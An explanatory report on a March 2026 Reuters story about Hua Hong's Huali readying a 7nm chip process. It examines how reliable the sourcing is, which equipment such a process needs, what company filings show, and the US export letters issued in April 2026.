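# Huali Microelectronics' 7nm chip process and the Chinese equipment behind it

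## What a 7nm process is and which machines it needs

Huali Microelectronics is the contract chipmaking business of Hua Hong Group, China's second-largest chipmaker. In March 2026 Reuters reported that Huali was preparing a 7-nanometre (7nm) process at its Shanghai plant with support from Chinese equipment makers. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is the only Chinese company that already makes 7nm chips. Reuters could not determine how Hua Hong achieved the process, how efficiently the line works or which major equipment suppliers took part, according to the story as published in Dawn, *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026).

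The United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China. Lin notes in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that the Netherlands and Japan control exports of the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. These restrictions work only as long as Chinese factories need the foreign machines, so the question of who supplies Huali matters well beyond one factory. A 7nm line that ran on Chinese equipment would be evidence that the need is shrinking, but if the line were full of imported machines, it would mostly show that Huali had bought enough of them in time.

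### The companies

A foundry is a company whose factories, called fabs, make chips that other companies design. The designer sends a finished design to the foundry for a first physical version, a step called tape-out, and orders larger quantities once the samples work. The foundry makes the chips on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 mm across. Each chip on a wafer is called a die until a machine cuts it out, and the share of dies that work is the yield.

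Hua Hong Group has seven fabs. The most advanced, Fab 6 in Shanghai, makes 22nm and 28nm chips, and Reuters reported that the 7nm work is also there. The group ranks sixth among the world's foundries, with annual revenue of about $4.5 billion, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. SMIC ranks third, with about $9.3 billion in 2025.

Huawei Technologies makes telecoms equipment and phones and designs its own processors, which SMIC manufactures. Three of the Reuters sources described it as Hua Hong's partner in the 7nm work. *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026) describes Huawei as a central organiser of China's equipment supply chain, backing lithography companies and helping connect them with chipmakers such as SMIC. SiCarrier, a Chinese equipment maker backed by Huawei, is the only supplier that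 Reuters named in connection with Huali's research.

### What the "7" refers to

"7nm" is the name of a generation of chipmaking technology, and no part of the chip has to measure 7 nanometres. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020), an industry forecast, warns that such names do not match the dimensions of the circuits. Engineers instead compare generations by pitch, the distance from a point on one line in a repeating pattern to the same point on the next line. The most important pitches are those of the gates (the electrodes that switch transistors on and off), the finest metal wires above them, and the fins (the thin upright ridges of silicon that carry the current in a modern transistor).

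The table compares two processes from Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest foundry. The 7nm figures come from WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm*. The 28nm gate pitch is a laboratory measurement reported in Dixon-Warren's *A review of TSMC 28nm Process Technology*.

| Pitch | TSMC 28nm | TSMC 7nm |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | 120 nm | 57 nm (64 nm in the faster version) |
| Finest wires | about 80 nm or wider | 40 nm |
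| Fins | none (flat transistors) | 30 nm |

The 28nm wire pitch in the table is an inference. *A Trip Down TSMC Memory Lane* (James, 2023) reports that TSMC's next process, 20nm, had wires at a 64 nm pitch and was the first whose wires were too close together to print in a single exposure. A single exposure could therefore still print the wires of the 28nm process. Between 28nm and 7nm, the spacing of both gates and wires roughly halved, so about four times as many transistors fit in the same area.

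Other manufacturers' 7nm processes are similar but not identical. WikiChip lists three of them, with gate pitches from 54 to 64 nm and finest wire pitches of 36 or 40 nm. Intel sold a comparable process as "10nm". In TSMC's 7nm process, the dimension closest to 7 nm is the fin width, which is 6 nm, the same as in its 10nm process. A report that Huali has "7nm" therefore identifies the general class of its process, but not how dense the circuits are or how well they perform.

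### Why AI chips need it, and how old it is

An AI processor does a very large number of simple calculations at once, so its speed depends heavily on how many transistors fit on one die and how much power they draw. The size of the die is limited because a lithography scanner, the machine that projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer, exposes a field of at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres, according to IEEE. TSMC's 7nm process fits about 65 million transistors per square millimetre in its faster version and 91 million in its denser one, so a die that filled the whole field at those densities would hold about 56 to 78 billion. Real chips hold fewer because not all of the area is dense logic. Compared with TSMC's 16nm process, 7nm has 3.3 times the logic gate density, and chips run 35–40% faster or use 65% less power.

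Chinese designers have few other places to get such chips made. The graphics-chip company Biren lost access to TSMC after Washington put it on a trade blacklist in 2023, and Beijing encourages Chinese firms to buy domestic AI chips even where it is legal to buy Nvidia's. Demand is set to rise, as Huawei plans a new Ascend AI processor every year through 2029 and has brought the next one forward to early 2027, according to Ma (2026) in the state-run Global Times article *China's chip push gains momentum*. Cost is also a smaller obstacle for AI chips than for phone chips. The news site heise online suggests AI accelerators as a plausible product for Huali because their buyers care less about the price of each chip.

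By the standards of the leading foundries, 7nm is old. TSMC began mass production in April 2018 and has made N6, a refined version, in volume since 2020. Its most advanced process in 2026 is 2nm, which heise online counts as three full generations ahead. If Huali succeeds, it will reach 7nm about eight years after TSMC did. SMIC has kept improving its 7nm-class process, and Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor uses the newest variant, N+3. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown that found denser circuits but a significant shortfall in efficiency against foreign rivals.

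### The route of a wafer through the fab

A fab builds a chip in layers, and for most layers the wafer goes through a similar set of machines. TSMC's 7nm process has fins, gates and thirteen levels of wiring, with connecting holes between the levels, so the wafer goes through these machines dozens of times. The steps below are in a typical order, which varies from layer to layer.

It starts with deposition, in which a machine coats the wafer with a very thin film of a material such as an insulator or a metal. The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research lead this market. US firms held 61% of it in 2024, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The most demanding variety, atomic layer deposition, builds the film one layer of atoms at a time.

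Lithography then draws the pattern. A machine called a track first coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid. Two Japanese companies, Tokyo Electron and Screen, made 96% of the advanced tracks in the data that Lin used, which date from about 2021. Next, the wafer moves into a scanner, which shines light through a mask that carries the pattern. Lenses shrink the image and project it onto the resist, and the scanner then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the image again, as ASML's *Lithography principles* explains. The Dutch company ASML dominates the scanner market. Nikon of Japan is the only other established maker of immersion scanners, the type that matters for 7nm, and had 9% of that market in Lin's data. After the exposure, a developer liquid washes away part of the resist and leaves the pattern standing.

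An etching machine makes the pattern permanent by removing the film, usually with a plasma, wherever the resist no longer covers it. Applied Materials and Lam Research lead in etching conducting layers, and Tokyo Electron leads in etching insulating ones.

The layers that form the transistors also require an ion implanter, which fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The United States is the main source of implanters; GII Research, a seller of market studies, names Applied Materials and Axcelis as the key producers.

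Cleaning follows, often more than once, because leftover resist or a stray particle can ruin a die. Morningstar's *Screen Holdings Co Ltd* estimates that Screen, the largest supplier of wet-cleaning machines, had 35% of the market in 2025. The surface is now uneven, which would blur the next image, so a polishing machine grinds it flat with a chemical slurry. This step is called chemical mechanical planarization (CMP), and Applied Materials is by far the largest supplier of the machines for it.

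Between these steps, inspection and measurement machines look for defects and check dimensions and overlay, which is how closely one pattern lines up with the pattern beneath it. IEEE's roadmap allows an overlay error of 3.6 nm for the 7nm generation. KLA of California has about 60% of this business, and Henry Fund (2026), a University of Iowa investment fund, sees no competitor of comparable scale. A fab can hardly correct errors it cannot measure, so weak inspection and measurement lowers yield even if every other machine on the line is good.

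ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA, none of them Chinese, were the five largest suppliers of chipmaking equipment in 2025, in a world market of $136.2 billion, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*.

### Why one exposure cannot print the finest layers

The finest detail that a scanner can print depends on its light and its optics. ASML gives the relation, known as the Rayleigh criterion, in this form:

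CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD is the smallest feature the machine can print, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process, including the resist and the design of the mask. Engineers can lower k1, but its physical limit is 0.25. For a dense row of lines, CD is half the pitch.

Immersion DUV scanners use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm. In air, their numerical aperture could not exceed 1. A film of water between the last lens and the wafer raises it to 1.35, the highest value for DUV in ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. With k1 at its minimum of 0.25, the formula gives 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or 35.7 nm, which corresponds to a pitch of about 71 nm.

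In production, the smallest pitch that one immersion exposure can print is about 76 to 80 nm, slightly above that theoretical minimum. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* lists a half-pitch resolution of 38 nm for one of the company's current immersion scanners, which is a pitch of 76 nm. TSMC's 7nm design rules also set the limit for single exposure at 76 nm. An older industry roadmap, ITRS's *Lithography* (2011), put it at a half-pitch of 40 nm, or a pitch of 80 nm.

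The finest wires in TSMC's 7nm process have a pitch of 40 nm. To print them in one exposure, an immersion scanner would need a k1 of 0.14, far below the minimum, which better resist or masks cannot lower. The fins, the gates and the lowest five levels of wiring are all too fine for one exposure, but the eight levels above them have pitches of 76 nm or more, which one exposure can print.

One solution is a shorter wavelength. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light of 13.5 nm, which nearly all materials absorb, so the machines work in a vacuum and focus the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Their numerical aperture is lower, 0.33 in the standard model, but the shorter wavelength more than compensates. A 40 nm pitch needs a k1 of 0.49, which is comfortably achievable. Only ASML makes EUV scanners, and export restrictions bar it from selling them to China.

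The alternative to EUV is multiple patterning, which builds one fine layer from several coarser exposures or from added deposition and etching steps. IEEE's roadmap includes versions of 7nm made with each method, and TSMC's first 7nm process used immersion scanners and multiple patterning throughout. TSMC chose a 40 nm wire pitch so that it could use double patterning, which SemiWiki says works down to 38 nm. The lack of EUV machines is therefore no reason to doubt the report about Huali.

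Multiple patterning raises costs, and each extra exposure lowers yield by adding chances for defects and misalignment. It also shifts some of the work from the scanner to deposition and etching machines, which favours Chinese suppliers. CSET put their share of the world market in 2024 at 7% in deposition and 11% in dry etching, both well up on 2019. Their lithography share had hardly changed, and was only 4% even in an older type of scanner used for mature chips.

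### Three meanings of "built with domestic equipment"

Domestic equipment here means chipmaking machines that Chinese companies build, even if some of the parts are foreign. Ownership can make a company hard to classify. CSET counts Mattson Technology, which is based in the United States, as Chinese because a Beijing company bought it in 2016. The larger ambiguity is how much of a production line must be domestic for the whole line to be called domestic.

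The Reuters phrase "support from domestic equipment suppliers" need only mean that some of the tools on the line are Chinese. Hua Hong was already using Chinese tools before anyone reported a 7nm process. CSET notes that the Chinese polishing-machine maker Hwatsing listed Hua Hong and SMIC among its users in its annual report for 2024. A chipmaker can use Chinese machines and still depend on foreign ones. In 2024, Chinese chipmakers bought $38 billion of equipment from the leading foreign toolmakers, according to a US congressional inquiry reported by the Taipei Times (2025).

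The claim that most of the tools are Chinese could be true even if the line depended completely on imports for one step. ASML's revenue in 2025 was $27.5 billion, about a fifth of the world equipment market. That fraction is only a rough guide, because the world total includes testing equipment. If a fab divided its spending in the same proportions, bought its scanners from ASML and bought everything else in China, four fifths of its equipment would be domestic by value, and probably more by number of machines, but it could not print any layer without the imported scanners.

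On the strictest reading, the line uses no foreign tools at all. Huali would then need a Chinese machine for every step, including tracks, implanters, inspection tools and, most importantly, an immersion scanner good enough for multiple patterning at 7nm. In March 2026 heise online judged Chinese lithography systems suitable only down to the 28nm generation. DIGITIMES's *Shanghai rises as China's lithography hub* (2026) relays reports, which had appeared by July, that a Chinese immersion scanner had entered mass production. Even if it had, that doesn't mean it can print 7nm layers at a useful yield. A scanner that appeared in the summer of 2026 could also hardly have supported research that Huali began in 2025, unless Huali had an early prototype.

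A production line without foreign tools might still use foreign materials. A fab uses photoresist for every layer it prints. Chinese suppliers hold less than 1% of the market for the type that immersion scanners use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026).

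## What the press reported about Huali in 2026, and on whose word

Nearly every public claim that Huali has a 7nm process goes back to one Reuters story by Fanny Potkin, dated 16 March 2026. The sources all spoke anonymously because the information was not meant to be public, and no company confirmed what they said. Some of the claims came from several people, but the one about Chinese equipment came from a single person.

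### The March story, claim by claim

| Claim | Who told Reuters |
|---|---|
| Hua Hong has developed technology that can produce AI chips, and Huali is preparing a 7nm process in Shanghai | Four people |
| Huawei has worked with Hua Hong on the 7nm technology | Three of the sources |
| Huali plans capacity for a few thousand 7nm wafers per month by the end of 2026, and more later | Two of the sources |
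| The chip designer Biren is using the 7nm line for a tape-out | One of the sources |
| Research began at Fab 6 in 2025 with support from Chinese equipment makers, including SiCarrier, which tested its machines in Shenzhen that year | A separate source |

Reuters did not disclose where its four sources work or how they know about the process. If several of them heard about it from the same colleague, they are little better as evidence than one source. Still, four people are much less likely to all be mistaken than one person is, and the story's best-supported claim is that Huali has a 7nm project.

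The claim is also more modest than Reuters' opening line suggests. That line says Hua Hong "has developed" the technology, but the next sentence says Huali is still "readying" the process, and a later one calls SMIC the only Chinese producer currently capable of 7nm. These statements are consistent if Huali's process was good enough to try out in March but Huali was not yet making chips for sale with it. The subheading "Test production underway" is stronger than the text below it, which describes research, a capacity plan and one customer's test design.

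The separate source linked Chinese suppliers to research and development, not to equipping a production line. SiCarrier tested its machines in Shenzhen, more than 1,000 km from Fab 6, at a facility that Reuters did not name. Reuters did not report what kind of machines they were, how well they worked, or whether Huali had any SiCarrier machines in its fab.

Tests at another site are normal for Chinese toolmakers. The memory maker JHICC lets them test new machines and materials on a working production line, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). A trial in Shenzhen would therefore be expected before a sale to Huali, but it doesn't show that a sale will follow.

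Reuters knew of SiCarrier's support but could not determine who the major equipment suppliers were, so it had not established that SiCarrier was one of them. The main suppliers could be Chinese, American, Japanese or Dutch. Reuters also did not establish how Hua Hong achieved the process or how efficiently it works. Huali might have developed the process itself, received much of it from Huawei or adapted SMIC's, and it might get many working chips from each wafer or very few.

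Hua Hong Group, Huali, its sister company Hua Hong Semiconductor, Huawei, SiCarrier and Biren did not respond to Reuters. ASML said only that it does not comment on questions about deliveries. These responses are weak evidence either way, because a Chinese chipmaker that still buys American machines has good reason to keep quiet about a 7nm project and little reason to deny a false report that flatters it. Shares in Hua Hong Semiconductor rose 12% that Monday, which suggests that investors believed the story or at least expected others to.

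### How the retellings went further

Dawn printed the story almost unchanged. Other outlets changed it, often by giving it a stronger headline. One site ran the Reuters text as *China's No. 2 Chipmaker to Begin Producing 7-Nanometer AI Chips* (2026). Heise online reported in its headline that production was already starting, but in the article it expected production to ramp up by the end of the year, and on a small scale. The Decoder's *Hua Hong becomes the second Chinese chipmaker to crack 7nm manufacturing* treated the process as mastered. The Decoder also left out what Reuters could not determine and repeated the claims about Biren and SiCarrier without mentioning that each came from one person.

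The coverage went furthest beyond its source on the equipment. Brandsit's *China is arming itself with AI chips. Hua Hong implements 7nm technology* said Hua Hong was "setting up its own 7-nm production lines" and took SiCarrier's involvement as a sign that China was building a manufacturing system "isolated from Western supply chains". That claim grew out of one person's remark about help with research. The Reuters story doesn't support it, and notes that SMIC uses ASML's machines for its own 7nm chips.

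Other articles changed the Reuters story in smaller ways. Aliyeva (2026), in *China builds Nvidia-TSMC alternative*, turned Huawei's collaboration into a "pivotal role" and Biren into "early customers" in the plural, but kept the warning about missing details. Cygnus (2026), in *China’s No. 2 chipmaker prepares 7nm process as Beijing pushes semiconductor self-reliance*, reworded the story under a Reuters dateline, so a reader could easily take the new wording for the agency's own. Cygnus reported that Hua Hong Semiconductor had already secured the 7.56 billion yuan ($1.1 billion) it planned to raise. The company registered the new shares only on 3 December 2026, according to its stock exchange filing under the Chinese name 华虹宏力 (2026). Cygnus also weakened the claim about Biren, describing the company as only "exploring" the process.

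The reports also differed slightly on the size of the line. Reuters wrote "a few thousand" wafers per month, while heise, The Decoder, TrendForce, Brandsit, Aliyeva and Cygnus wrote "several thousand".

In an April follow-up, which the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard carried, Reuters cited its own March report and repeated that Huali's research had begun with SiCarrier's support. It no longer mentioned that this came from one source. Around the same time, Tom's Hardware's *US stops exports of chip-making tools to China's number two chip maker* cited Reuters as saying that Huali was "starting to build" a 7nm line, although Reuters had reported in March that Biren was already using that line.

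Several outlets were more careful. TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts “Chinese ASML” by 2030* (2026) wrote that a second Chinese 7nm foundry "may be emerging". Trivium China's *Hua Hong eyes 7nm chip production* (2026) described the achievement as conditional on success, with a caveat about the initial volume. Li asked in the headline of *China's Hua Hong reportedly develops 7nm process* whether the news was a breakthrough or a bottleneck. In the body of its article, heise stressed that little was known about the manufacturing and thought it plausible that Hua Hong was adopting SMIC's process.

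The careful versions are closer to what Reuters wrote, but they also retell its story, so they add no evidence to it.

### An earlier report from Nikkei

The nearest thing to independent support is Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, published on 25 February 2026, three weeks before the Reuters story. It named Hua Hong among the companies behind a national push for more advanced chips. According to TrendForce's summary of the article, Hua Hong, which used to concentrate on older processes, is joining the move into advanced production while central and local governments press the main chipmakers to expand.

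Reuters wrote in March that nobody had previously reported Hua Hong's development of a 7nm process. That seems right for the specific project at Huali, but Nikkei had already reported the general direction. According to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026), SMIC, Hua Hong and several chipmakers with links to Huawei are "expanding or aiming to start" production at the 7nm or even the 5nm level. SMIC was already producing, so Hua Hong was presumably among those aiming to start. It is harder to tell how far Nikkei had confirmed a project.

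Logos Press' retelling of the Nikkei report, *China to Boost 7nm Chip Production 25-Fold by 2030*, adds that Hua Hong had begun work on advanced technology with Huawei's support. If this detail came from Nikkei's own sources, a second news organisation had heard about Huawei's role before Reuters published it. But the detail is weak support at best for Huawei's role at Hua Hong, because TrendForce's longer summary mentions Huawei only as part of the national expansion and doesn't connect it to Hua Hong.

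### Huawei as partner and possible customer

Reuters' three sources on Huawei's collaboration did not explain, at least in print, what Huawei contributed. It could have supplied engineers, knowledge of SMIC's process, machines from companies it backs, or a promise of orders. These would mean quite different things for Huali's independence. If Huawei provided a finished process, Huali would have shown less ability of its own than if it had developed the process with some advice.

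The April story added a possible commercial reason for the partnership. It appeared on 28 April, according to FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), and was mainly about a US order that stopped certain tool shipments to two Hua Hong sites. The story's author, Karen Freifeld, also reported that Huawei was planning to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong. She attributed this to "other sources" without saying how many. They may overlap with the people who spoke to Reuters in March, so the April story cannot count as fully independent confirmation of the March one.

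Huawei has a motive for finding another foundry. Many of the processor dies in its 2025 flagship AI chip, the Ascend 910C, reportedly came from TSMC. In a 2026 report on Huawei's chips, the research group Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile of foreign-made wafers this year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. More of the dies now have to come from Chinese fabs, where Huawei competes with other chip designers for manufacturing capacity.

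Epoch AI considers the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor, a tighter near-term limit on Huawei's production than the supply of processor dies. Extra wafers from Huali would do little to raise production of processors held back by a shortage of HBM, but could help more with the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses a more common type of memory and makes up half of the estimated output for 2026.

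It is unclear which chips Huawei would move. Epoch AI attributes the processor dies of the Ascend 950 and its successor, the 960, to SMIC's N+3 process, and expects the 970, due in late 2028, to use the next SMIC version. Engineers design a chip for a particular process, so to make an existing Ascend at Huali, Huawei would need either a process there that closely matches SMIC's or a redesign of the chip. A shared process would let Huawei divide orders between the two foundries with much less work, which makes heise's guess about SMIC's process more interesting. Reuters did not report how the transfer would work.

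### Biren's test chip

Biren is the only customer that Reuters described as already using the line. If Reuters' one source was right, Biren's tape-out is the most concrete sign of progress in the March story. A designer can't finish a chip for a process until the foundry has supplied design rules, so Huali must have settled at least a preliminary version of them. The tape-out does not show that the chips worked, because a foundry needs months to process the first wafers and designers often have to correct the first version of a chip.

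Reuters did not name the chip. The most likely candidate is Biren's next generation of graphics processors, the BR2xx series, which Caixin's *Biren Unveils 1,024-GPU Optical Super Node Architecture* (2026) still described as "upcoming" on 21 July. Biren was showing a design that links up to 1,024 of these processors with optical connections. It was also selling new shares to increase production of its next-generation chips, according to The Next Web's *China’s Biren raises $892M to build GPUs that can take on Nvidia* (2026). The Bamboo Works expected research spending on the new generation to remain a drain, after a year in which Biren spent nearly 1.48 billion yuan on research and development, more than its revenue.

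All this is consistent with a foundry working on a new Biren chip in 2026, but it does not connect the chip to Huali. SMIC is another possible manufacturer. TrendForce relayed an earlier report that SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity, which would leave more capacity for smaller designers such as Cambricon, MetaX and Biren. If a BR2xx chip reached the market, that would therefore not prove that Huali's line works. Biren would have to name the foundry, or someone would have to open the chip and find features that distinguish Huali's process from SMIC's.

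No report up to early December 2026 appears to give the result of the tape-out or to name a customer for the line other than Biren and Huawei. Huawei's orders were still only planned when Reuters wrote about them.

### A few thousand wafers a month

Two people gave Reuters the capacity target. Capacity is the number of wafers a line could process each month with the machines it has. A line can reach a capacity target while running half empty, or while most of its dies fail. Aliyeva's version, that Huali aims for an "output" of several thousand wafers, is therefore a stronger claim than the original.

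If "a few thousand" means 3,000 to 5,000 wafers, Huali's 7nm line would have 0.2 to 0.4% of TSMC's volume, which heise puts at about 1.3 million wafers per month across older and newer processes. It would be a larger share of China's output of "relatively advanced" chips, which Nikkei's sources put at fewer than 20,000 wafers, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. TrendForce gives these figures without a time unit, but Asia Business Daily's *Nikkei Asia* and Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* both treat them as monthly, which fits the size of the industry.

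By Nikkei's figures, Huali's first phase would add at least 15 to 25% to China's existing advanced output, but supply only about 4 to 6% of the roughly 80,000 extra wafers that the national target requires. Most of the rest would have to come from SMIC, chipmakers linked to Huawei, or later expansion at Hua Hong. Some of Nikkei's sources described a much larger goal of adding another 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030.

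Nikkei also reported doubts that production could grow that far, because US export controls limit access to the machines needed. As for demand, one executive at a Chinese chip developer told Nikkei Asia that all such developers had turned to domestic manufacturers, after previously using TSMC or Samsung by default. Nikkei's sources thought that even a drastic increase in output would probably not meet local demand. Huali should therefore have little trouble finding customers if its chips work and the price is tolerable.

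As of 5 December 2026, no published report appears to say whether Huali has met its target, abandoned it or fallen behind, and the deadline is still a few weeks away. Hua Hong Semiconductor had a record third quarter, with profit up 147.1%, but the summary in *Hua Hong Grace eyes silicon photonics expansion* (Li, 2026) is about power management chips and silicon photonics, which carries data as light. The focus on other products is weak evidence of a delay at 7nm, because a company under US restrictions gains little from advertising a 7nm line. The restrictions are a better reason to expect a delay. They began in April, eight months before the deadline, and stopped shipments of some American tools to the fab where Huali was developing the process.

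## What company filings and US export orders show about the factory

The company that the press linked to the 7nm work probably doesn't run the factory. Two companies use the name Huali. In 2026 Hua Hong Group sold one of them to its publicly listed affiliate, Hua Hong Semiconductor, and kept the other. Fab 6, one of two sites that the US government singled out in April, probably belongs to the company it kept.

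### The two Huali companies

Hua Hong Semiconductor, which is listed in Shanghai and Hong Kong, announced in August 2025 that it wanted to buy Shanghai Huali Microelectronics. It renamed itself Hua Hong Grace Semiconductor (华虹宏力 in Chinese) in June 2026. On 2 April 2026 the Shanghai Stock Exchange sent it questions about the deal, including whether Hua Hong Group would still own foundries that competed with the listed company. To answer, the company had to describe how the group divides its factories.

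According to 华虹宏力's reply in May, Huali Microelectronics makes chips on 65/55nm and 40nm processes and has capacity for 38,000 wafers per month. Processes finer than 40nm stay with an unnamed business called "Company A" and its subsidiaries. These companies mainly make logic chips for customers who want high speed from a single chip. A list of the group's other companies includes two more that do foundry work, Shanghai Huali Integrated Circuit Manufacturing and an unnamed "Company B". Outside the listed company, only Company A and its subsidiaries do foundry work, so these two should be subsidiaries of Company A.

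| Company | Owner in December 2026 | Processes | Fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua Hong Semiconductor | Hua Hong Group controls it with about a quarter of the shares | 40nm and coarser | Fabs 1, 2, 3, 7 and 9 |
| Huali Microelectronics | Hua Hong Semiconductor | 65/55nm and 40nm | one 300 mm line |
| Huali Integrated Circuit | Hua Hong Group, apparently through Company A | finer than 40nm | probably Fab 6 |

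The last entry in the table, Fab 6's operator, is an inference. Fab 6 makes 28nm and 22nm chips, which puts it on Company A's side of the line. The fab count also supports this, since the listed company has five of the group's seven fabs and Huali Microelectronics has one, which leaves Fab 6. Huali Integrated Circuit is the only manufacturer the listed company names on that side. It used to be a subsidiary of Huali Microelectronics, but the two separated in a demerger that ended in August 2025, according to the listed company's half-year report (华虹宏力, *2026 年半年度报告*, 2026). Company B could also be the operator, but nothing connects it to Fab 6.

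A shared history would explain why the Huali Microelectronics website still lists Fab 6 and why Reuters used that company's name for the 7nm project. The research began in 2025, possibly while the two companies were still one business.

Huali Microelectronics' accounts also suggest that the 7nm work is happening elsewhere, because its research budget looks too small to cover it. The company spent 245 million yuan (about $36 million) on research and development in 2025, down from 326 million the year before. Spending on logic and radio chip research fell from 140 million to 60 million yuan, while more than half of the budget went to a high-voltage process for display driver chips. Biren, which only designs chips, spent about six times Huali's total research budget in a year.

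The company also told the exchange that a fab's range of processes is fixed when it is built, and that going below 40nm takes simultaneous advances in deposition, etching and lithography. It was arguing that the group's foundries do not compete with each other, but the same point applies to Fab 6. A fab equipped for 22nm would need many new machines to make 7nm chips.

None of this confirms that a 7nm process exists. "Finer than 40nm" could describe a 28nm line or a 7nm line, and the company did not need to be more specific to answer the exchange. It also withheld the names of two group companies, so it may have left out other sensitive facts. To check the answer about competition, its financial adviser and lawyers interviewed people at Hua Hong Group, the listed company and Company A, searched public records and obtained a statement from the group. They did not list inspecting Company A's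 factories as one of their steps.

### Where the 7.56 billion yuan goes

Hua Hong Semiconductor, the listed company, raised this money alongside the purchase of Huali Microelectronics, and its reply to the exchange sets out how it will spend the money. Cygnus's version of the March story, however, could easily lead a reader to assume that the money was for 7nm.

| Use | Million yuan |
|---|---|
| New line for finishing image sensors | 2,530 |
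| Replacing and upgrading machines on the existing line | 765 |
| Developing a process for power-management chips | 562 |
| Repaying debt | 675 |
| Working capital and advisers' fees | 3,025 |

None of the projects is for 7nm chips. The largest is for image sensors, the chips that capture pictures in cameras. In better sensors, light enters through the back of the silicon. Making them takes extra steps that Huali Microelectronics cannot yet perform, so it buys this service from Huali Integrated Circuit, another part of the group. The new line, due in 2027, is meant mainly to replace that service, so the company expects it to return only 4.47% a year.

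This project would send some money to Huali Integrated Circuit, the probable operator of Fab 6. Huali Microelectronics plans to buy part of the equipment from that company, which performs these steps for no other customer. The machines originally cost 559 million yuan (about $81 million), though the sale price may differ. Huali Integrated Circuit could spend the proceeds on 7nm equipment, but they would be small compared with the cost of an advanced production line. If the machines are in Fab 6, removing them would also free some space there.

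Almost half of the total is for debt, working capital and fees, so it is less tied to a particular purpose. The company reserves this part for itself and its wholly owned subsidiaries, which do not include Company A or Huali Integrated Circuit. In July, 华虹宏力 announced that China's securities regulator had approved the plan. The approval required the company to keep strictly to the documents it had filed with the exchange, and spending the money on a 7nm line at Fab 6 would violate them.

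The purchase did not give Hua Hong Group cash for Fab 6 either. As 华虹宏力's financial adviser said in December, the listed company paid the 8.27 billion yuan price in new shares, apart from fractions of a share. Hua Hong Group received about 65% of the new shares and cannot sell them for 36 months. The other sellers were three investment funds, including the second phase of China's national chip fund.

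By December 2026 both parts of the deal were complete. The exchange approved it on 18 June and the regulator on 8 July. 黄 (2026) reported in *收购华力微！“半导体巨头”华虹宏力股本完成变更，12英寸产能迎来补强* that ownership of Huali Microelectronics passed to the listed company on 3 September. Investors then paid 128.06 yuan a share for new stock, almost three times the 43.34 yuan a share at which the sellers of Huali Microelectronics had received theirs. 华虹宏力 reported net proceeds of 7.50 billion yuan.

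Buyers of Hua Hong Semiconductor's shares acquired a stake in the group's older processes. If the division described in the May reply holds, any profit from 7nm chips would go to Company A and its owners, so the 12% rise in the share price after the March story is weak evidence of who would benefit from the process.

### What Washington ordered in April 2026

In the week before 28 April, the US Commerce Department sent letters telling at least a handful of equipment companies to halt certain shipments of "tools and other materials" to two Hua Hong sites, Fab 6 and Fab 8a. Freifeld learned this from two people familiar with the matter, who believed that Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were among the recipients. The department declined to comment.

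In an is-informed letter, the department informs a company that it needs an export licence for certain goods, customers or destinations. The requirement takes effect without the months of drafting and publication that a new regulation involves. It applies only to companies that receive a letter, and the text is usually not public. FDD, a Washington think tank, called the April letters an immediate ban. Formally, a supplier can still apply for a licence, but it has to stop shipping in the meantime, and the department may refuse.

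Washington used the same method in 2022, when it sent letters to Nvidia and AMD about their best AI chips, and to Lam, Applied Materials and KLA about shipments to advanced Chinese fabs. It later turned those restrictions into rules that apply to more companies. Freifeld notes that under the Trump administration, the department has sent such letters fairly often but has not always turned them into regulations. Without a regulation, an equipment maker that received no letter in April could still rely on the older rules.

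The main one of those rules, dating from October 2022, requires a licence for American equipment going to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. For logic chips, "advanced" means a process of 16/14nm or finer, or any process whose transistors are not flat. Foundries generally make 28nm and 22nm chips with flat transistors, so the rule did not cover Fab 6 as long as it made nothing more advanced. The US also restricts exports of some highly specialised machines to anywhere in China, but a 28nm fab could buy most ordinary etching, deposition and inspection machines.

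A fab that starts work on 7nm chips crosses the threshold for US export controls, but its suppliers may not know that it has. Freifeld writes that it can be difficult to pinpoint which factories produce advanced chips. A company that knew Fab 6 only from Huali's website would have thought it was a 28/22nm plant. The letters removed that uncertainty by naming the sites.

### What the letters suggest about the machines inside

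The letters make most sense if American machines were still going to Fab 6, or were about to, though Washington could have acted purely as a precaution. But one of Freifeld's sources said that suppliers stood to lose billions of dollars in sales, especially if they were equipping a plant under construction or one being converted to more advanced chips. For comparison, Hua Hong Semiconductor spent 12.9 billion yuan (about $1.9 billion) on all its plant, equipment and other long-term assets in 2025. If the source was right, Hua Hong Group was planning to rely heavily on American equipment at these sites, which fits poorly with the idea of a factory isolated from Western suppliers.

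Judging by the likely recipients, the letters mainly affected equipment for deposition, etching, inspection and measurement. None of the three companies makes lithography scanners, so the letters don't show which scanners Fab 6 uses.

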